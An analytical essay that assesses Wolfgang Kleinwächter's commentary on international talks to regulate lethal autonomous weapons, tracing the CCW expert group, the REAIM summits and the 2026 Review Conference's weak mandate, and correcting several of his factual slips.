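Kleinwächter has spent much of his career defending the multistakeholder approach to the internet, in which governments make policy together with companies, engineers and civil society. In the CircleID outlook he extends this approach to military AI, where he sees a growing need for the military, the private sector and the technical community to work together. He also fears that AI weapons will reach terrorists and organised crime. He cites the final report of GC REAIM, the commission that grew out of the first REAIM summit. The report recommended involving state and non-state participants equally in consultations. He believes this proposal "inspired" resolution 80/58, in which the Assembly stressed the importance of a multistakeholder approach.

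The influence is plausible but hard to separate from that of the Dutch government. The Netherlands launched the REAIM summits and backed the commission. In 2024, it and South Korea, the host of the second summit, sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on military AI, which 80/58 continues. The report and the resolution may resemble each other because the same diplomats backed both. Kleinwächter dates the report to May 2025 in one text and July in the other, but the commission launched it in September.

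Some of the best evidence for his argument is a dispute he describes in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026*. By his account, the AI company Anthropic would let the US government use its models only if the government promised not to deploy autonomous weapons beyond human control or carry out unwarranted surveillance of Americans. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the company's contracts and declared it a security risk, arguing that private firms have no right to interfere in military operations. On 26 March a Californian court sided with Anthropic. Kleinwächter asks whether companies or the government should control AI in national security, but does not answer the question.

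The case partly supports Kleinwächter. A supplier had tried to impose a limit on autonomous weapons that states had failed to agree on in more than ten years of talks, so diplomats who never hear from suppliers miss relevant information. But a company's terms apply only to its own products, and an army can buy from a competitor. Hegseth's reaction also suggests that governments will give companies little say in such decisions. Internet policy needs the consent of the people who run the networks, because they have to carry it out. Armies depend on their suppliers too, but governments give the orders and can keep the details secret. A multistakeholder approach to weapons is therefore realistic for consultations but much less so for the decisions that follow.

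Kleinwächter has found governments reluctant even in his own field. In the DENIC survey of late 2025, he wrote that many of them pay only "lip service" to the multistakeholder model, and that they kept everyone else out of the final negotiations on the UN's information-society review. He also noted that the outcome document left out both the CCW talks and the military use of AI. Governments did not add autonomous weapons to the internet community's official agenda, although his three panels had raised the subject there.

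The REAIM summits are a better test, since they already bring officials together with companies and researchers. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the outcome document in The Hague in 2023. About as many endorsed the one in Seoul, this time without China. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the outcome document. Despite the open format and non-binding text, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused to sign, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI. It quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned that the UN's efforts might become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

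Kleinwächter wrote very little about the REAIM summits. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in February 2026* has items on an AI summit in New Delhi, two security conferences in Munich and a meeting of Gulf and other states in Kuwait, but none on the A Coruña summit. His DENIC report for April to June lists seven global forums on AI and leaves out REAIM. He does report that in the same month as A Coruña, the United States, China and Russia all signed the New Delhi declaration, which he describes as very general. They do not object to non-binding statements about AI in general, but they evidently saw a statement about its use in war differently.

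In January 2026, Kleinwächter asked whether the Geneva exchanges under resolution 80/58 were "another reason for hope". DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* has no item on those exchanges, but it does cover the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. Participants there demanded that humans keep the final say over critical uses of AI, including military ones. The Dialogue's mandate covers only non-military AI, so it could not act on the military part of that demand.

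### The rolling text and the "deadlock" of March 2026

The complaint that the talks were moving in circles is fair about the decision to negotiate, which states had put off year after year, but less fair about the text. The draft consists of numbered boxes, each on one subject, and by early 2026 participants were arguing over single phrases. At an informal consultation that winter, some of them objected that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14, No. 1*. If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, traceability means that investigators can reconstruct why its software identified the ambulance as a target. Without it, they may never find out whether the fault lay with the commander, the manufacturer or the data. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems and any that do not allow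 for human control.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected, among other things, to a phrase in the draft's Box IV, which deals with preventing harm over a weapon's whole life. The box listed measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch wanted the phrase deleted because it made the measures look optional, when some of them are already obligations for many states. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The wording would matter most if the draft became a treaty, because it could determine whether a government that stopped testing its drones after each software update was breaking a rule or only falling short of good practice.

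The chair, Robert in den Bosch, planned to go through the draft box by box in March, without a general debate, and then look for compromises. He hoped to hand a finished text to the Review Conference and urged delegations not to raise new ideas. He said states urgently needed to make progress, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* on the second day of the session. Varella (2026), who follows the talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote afterwards that delegates had stressed the need for strong rules on human control and the protection of civilians.

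Kleinwächter's account in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in March 2026* is bleaker. "As expected", he writes, delegates made no significant progress, and the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine in particular continued to block an agreement. He does not say what each objected to. Their reasons probably differ, so a concession that satisfied one might not satisfy the others. Ukraine is defending itself with drones against a larger army, while China, if Peixi Xu read its position correctly, would join a ban that also bound its rivals.

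In the quarterly version of this report, Kleinwächter quotes the draft's description of the weapons as "capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. He writes that they are "now defined" this way, although the text was still a draft. The wording he quotes requires all three abilities, as India, Japan and Singapore had asked. An earlier version had "identify and/or select", which left open whether all three were required.

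### Whether states had agreed on two tiers

Over half a year, Kleinwächter described the status of the two-tier approach in four ways. In his survey of July to September 2025, he called it the "basic idea" behind a possible agreement. In January 2026, he described it as an existing agreement. In his monthly report for March, he wrote that "the majority of states" favour it, and in his quarterly report on the same session, that there was a consensus on it "in principle".

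The evidence best supports the majority version. It fits the SIPRI chapter, which describes growing backing, and resolution 80/57, in which the Assembly mentioned Guterres's call for a two-tier treaty without committing anyone to it. The United States and Russia still voted against the resolution. In both of Kleinwächter's reports on the March session, the sentence about the two tiers comes just before the list of the five states blocking an agreement, which they could do because the body decides by consensus.

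He may be right in a weaker sense. Delegates had spent more than a year on a draft that combined prohibitions with rules for the remaining weapons, and a government that rejected this structure would have had little reason to negotiate its wording. But accepting two tiers commits a state to very little until it knows what belongs in the first. Even a sceptical government can accept a first tier that only repeats existing law, whereas the broader ban in Kleinwächter's summary might cover systems it wants to build. States agreed more about the outline than about which weapons to prohibit, and he tends to report agreement on the outline as if it also settled the prohibitions.

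### The final session and the autumn vote

From 31 August to 4 September 2026, the GGE held the last session of its mandate. The talks ran over, and on 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to an AFP report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, put the number at 128 in The Express Tribune's version of the report, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is roughly the whole membership of the CCW, as expected of a group that works by consensus, and it suggests that none of the five states Kleinwächter had named in March blocked the text.

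The deadlock ended, at least on the text. AFP fairly described the result as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, since states can agree on what an autonomous weapon is and still refuse to give one up. The definition is still useful because the lack of one had long been a reason for delay.

He seems to have given the session little prominence. On DENIC's *Internet Governance* page, the summaries of his reports for September and for the third quarter list the UN Security Council's debate on AI, the BRICS summit and the review of the Global Digital Compact, but not the agreement in Geneva. The summary of his October report, which DENIC published on 17 November, the second day of the Review Conference, mentions autonomous weapons again.

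By then the First Committee had apparently voted again. An undated Stop Killer Robots headline, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, gives a figure that matches none of the votes from 2023 to 2025, so it probably refers to a vote in autumn 2026. If so, support had barely changed since 2023, when 164 states voted for Austria's first resolution in the same committee. The Review Conference then agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to rules, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

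## The Review Conference of November 2026 and his verdict on it

The GGE's mandate expired in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would replace it. Delegates met in Geneva on Monday 16 November and were due to finish on Friday, but continued until almost 5 a.m. on Saturday. They gave the GGE two more years and told it to write "an instrument" on autonomous weapons, leaving open until 2028 whether the instrument would be legally binding. Three days later, Kleinwächter published his verdict in the CircleID article *Filibuster in Geneva*.

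### From "protocol" to "instrument"

In the CCW, a protocol is a treaty that binds the states that join it, while an instrument can be any agreed document, including voluntary guidelines. Supporters of a treaty therefore wanted the mandate to include the words "negotiate" and "protocol".

On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's committees, released a draft mandate for a "draft protocol" by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft a year earlier. The United States preferred a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed. In its working paper it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous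 functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly. The table compares the proposals with the decision, using 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
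| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of open legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

By the middle of the week 98 states had backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties. That count shows support for a treaty better than the 163 votes for the First Committee's resolution of 29 October, because the resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" without specifying its legal force. Even so, Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained.

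Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced changes in the wording over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's draft in square brackets, which usually mark text as disputed. On Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They offered a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and later the same mixture without the presumption.

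At about two in the morning, the text had been cut to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

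Løvold favours a treaty, but Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, also attributes the outcome to Russian objections. Accounts differ on who else resisted binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel in its summary, but a version updated three hours later left out Israel. Before the talks began, *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, had named those three countries and India.

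### What the GGE may now do

Under the new mandate, the GGE will set out which principles of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how armies should put them into practice. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form for the document, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. All of this requires consensus, but the mandate still goes a step further than the last one, under which the group could only collect elements for an instrument. Kleinwächter understates the new mandate when he writes that the group may "discuss the possibility" of developing one.

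The conference also endorsed the elements the GGE had agreed in September. Their definition still covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets on their own and may kill, but it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack has chosen the specific target and the timing. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily.

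The ICRC complained in a working paper that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of IHL because it could not agree on prohibitions. The text omits a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, although the ban had wide support. An army that sent a drone over a province's towns for a week, with software choosing the targets, would be ignoring the recommended limits. Such an attack might well be unlawful anyway, but lawyers would have to argue that from general principles, case by case, instead of citing a rule against the weapon.

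### His case against the result

Kleinwächter calls the result "sobering". In his view, diplomats are holding another round of talks while weapons developers advance quickly, and generals have "more or less a free pass" to use autonomous weapons at their own discretion. He describes Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as testing grounds for AI-supported warfare. He expects the "human in the loop", the person who has to approve an attack, to become a formality.

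Many others share his complaint about the pace. In their appeal before the conference, Guterres and Spoljaric warned that the gap between the technology and its regulation had widened in three years. In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported that humanitarian groups saw military AI advancing far faster than diplomacy.

The "free pass" is an exaggeration. Generals remain subject to IHL and to their own governments' rules, and the conference changed neither. The mandate that treaty supporters wanted would not have restrained anyone soon either. Under Schialer's timetable, a draft would have been ready in 2028, and a CCW protocol enters into force only six months after twenty states have accepted it. The delay still matters, because armies are buying these systems and training with them in the meantime, and a government that depends on a weapon will be harder to persuade to give it up.

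The essay contains several slips. Kleinwächter dates the GGE to 2013, but states created it in 2016 (Ausdruck 2019). He misspells Izumi Nakamitsu's name and calls her the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, but she is the High Representative for Disarmament Affairs and an Under-Secretary-General, one rank lower. His link to "the final document" leads to Schialer's October draft, which contains the protocol that he says had disappeared.

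He also mistakenly writes that the conference chairman, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, put the final document "to a vote". The delegates adopted it by consensus. The Swiss foreign ministry wrote that they "agreed on a mandate" in a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. This slip matters more than the others because supporters of a treaty would probably have won a vote.

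### The Maven figures

As evidence, Kleinwächter says the US military attacked more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with the support of Maven, the Pentagon's software for combining satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and picking out possible targets. He places these attacks in the "Iran-Iraq War", which ended in 1988, but he evidently means the 2026 war with Iran. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots had also mentioned American use of military AI in Iran when it described reports of serious harm to civilians.

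He gives no source for the numbers. If they are right, American forces attacked about 340 targets a day, or roughly one every four minutes. That pace does not rule out careful review, because many officers can work at once. A hundred officers would each have had three or four targets a day. To show that approval had become a formality, one would need to know how long each officer spent on a target, what evidence they could see and how often they refused approval. It would also matter how many of the targets came from Maven, because "supported by" could mean that the software proposed them or only that it displayed the map.

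Like several of his earlier examples, Maven is not an autonomous weapon if an officer picks the target and decides when to strike it. Even if states had adopted a protocol with the GGE's September definition years ago, it would not have covered most such attacks. Kleinwächter's worry about the human in the loop is still reasonable, and it suggests a weakness in the definition. An army could keep its weapons outside the rules by having someone click "approve" on every target, however little that person knew about it. The recommendation on automation bias addresses part of this problem, but it is written for autonomous weapons, and governments would have to extend it to software like Maven themselves.

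### A filibuster or a veto

In the US Senate, a minority can use a filibuster to hold up a vote it expects to lose, traditionally by making very long speeches. The comparison fits some of what happened in Geneva. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and by the end of the week the conference had adopted neither an agenda nor its rules of procedure. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour at earlier CCW meetings, where some states used procedural arguments to prevent any substantive debate. Two more years of talks are also a delay, though they may bring other results.

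A filibuster delays a vote, but Russia had no vote to delay. Under the consensus rule, it only had to keep objecting to a word, and the majority rewrote the sentence until Russia stopped objecting. Sixty senators can end a filibuster, whereas 98 states in Geneva had no way to override Russia. Deadlines would have been a weak remedy for the same reason. If states had agreed to finish a protocol by 2028, Russia or the United States could still have refused the text that year.

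The consensus rule explains how one government could stop the others, but not why it wanted to. Under the same rule, states agreed to ban blinding lasers and, in 2003, to a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, neither of which placed much of a burden on the major armies. The rule is a far greater obstacle to restricting weapons those armies want.

The rule also allowed any of the 98 to refuse the weak mandate. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to do so beforehand, calling anything aimed at less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources". None did, evidently because they thought it would be worse to leave the GGE with no mandate. By speaking of filibustering, Kleinwächter makes it sound as if all the diplomats had been wasting time together, although most of them had spent the week asking to negotiate.

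### Whether the way to a treaty is open

Kleinwächter quotes Nakamitsu's more hopeful reading. She conceded that the result fell short of people's hopes, but she considered the agreement to continue a success in the current political climate and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward".

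The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it saw the large majority supporting negotiations as a strong signal. Campaigners were harsher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, spoke of "an empty agreement" that would drag out the discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk.

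Nakamitsu is right that the text allows the GGE to recommend a protocol. But a government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 can reject that recommendation in 2028, so some government would have to change its mind first. Governments do change their positions, as the United States did when it turned against Austria's resolutions after voting for them in 2023 and 2024. The timing is unlucky, however, because the GGE has to report in 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029.

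One can also object that governments have more options than a treaty or nothing. Armies could test their weapons more strictly and train officers to question them without any new law, and governments could agree on voluntary rules while they argue about binding ones. Japan took roughly this view in 2024, when it called for effective rules instead of legally binding provisions. The American argument about speed also has some force, since software changes faster than treaties do. But the United States had refused to endorse REAIM's non-binding document in A Coruña only nine months earlier, which makes its stated preference for voluntary rules less convincing. Delegates also offered a mixture of binding and voluntary provisions on the last night, and Russia refused to negotiate on that too. The objection is a good reason to work on voluntary measures now, but it doesn't answer the ICRC's case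 for prohibitions, because the governments that most need restraining are free to ignore a voluntary rule.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want rules on these weapons will have to pursue them elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2021) had already raised this option before the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, when it described the decision as one between a mandate for a protocol and negotiations outside the CCW. States chose neither, and five years later they still had no mandate for a treaty. Russia and the United States have little reason to fear a move outside the CCW unless other states actually prepare for one.

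Outside the CCW, willing states could move much faster. Many governments were unhappy with the CCW's revised rules on landmines in 1996, so Canada invited them to write a complete ban, which they signed fourteen months later. A group led by Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. States could also go through the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, so its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. There is no finished treaty text on autonomous weapons yet, but states could start from the GGE's elements and add the prohibitions that consensus kept out.

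The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty can still influence countries that stay out by making a weapon disreputable and harder to sell. It can also lose members when a threat grows. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear an attack by Russia, which never gave up its own mines. 日本時事新聞 raises the same worry for Japan, which would be bound by a treaty while China, North Korea and Russia remained free to build what they liked.

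A CCW protocol would not remove that worry, since it too would bind only the states that joined. But the large military powers help to write a protocol and may then accept it, as the United States, Russia and China all did with the protocol on blinding lasers. Their presence is worth some delay if they are prepared to accept limits in the end. On the evidence of November 2026, two of them are not. A separate treaty therefore looks like the better way to get clear prohibitions, though it would probably do little to change what those two armies do. States could also negotiate one while continuing the GGE, the only talks on these weapons that include every major military power.

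The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress to the CCW's annual meeting on 10 to 12 November that year. The group's own report, with its recommendation on legal status, is due at the annual meeting in 2028. The next Review Conference will be in 2031.
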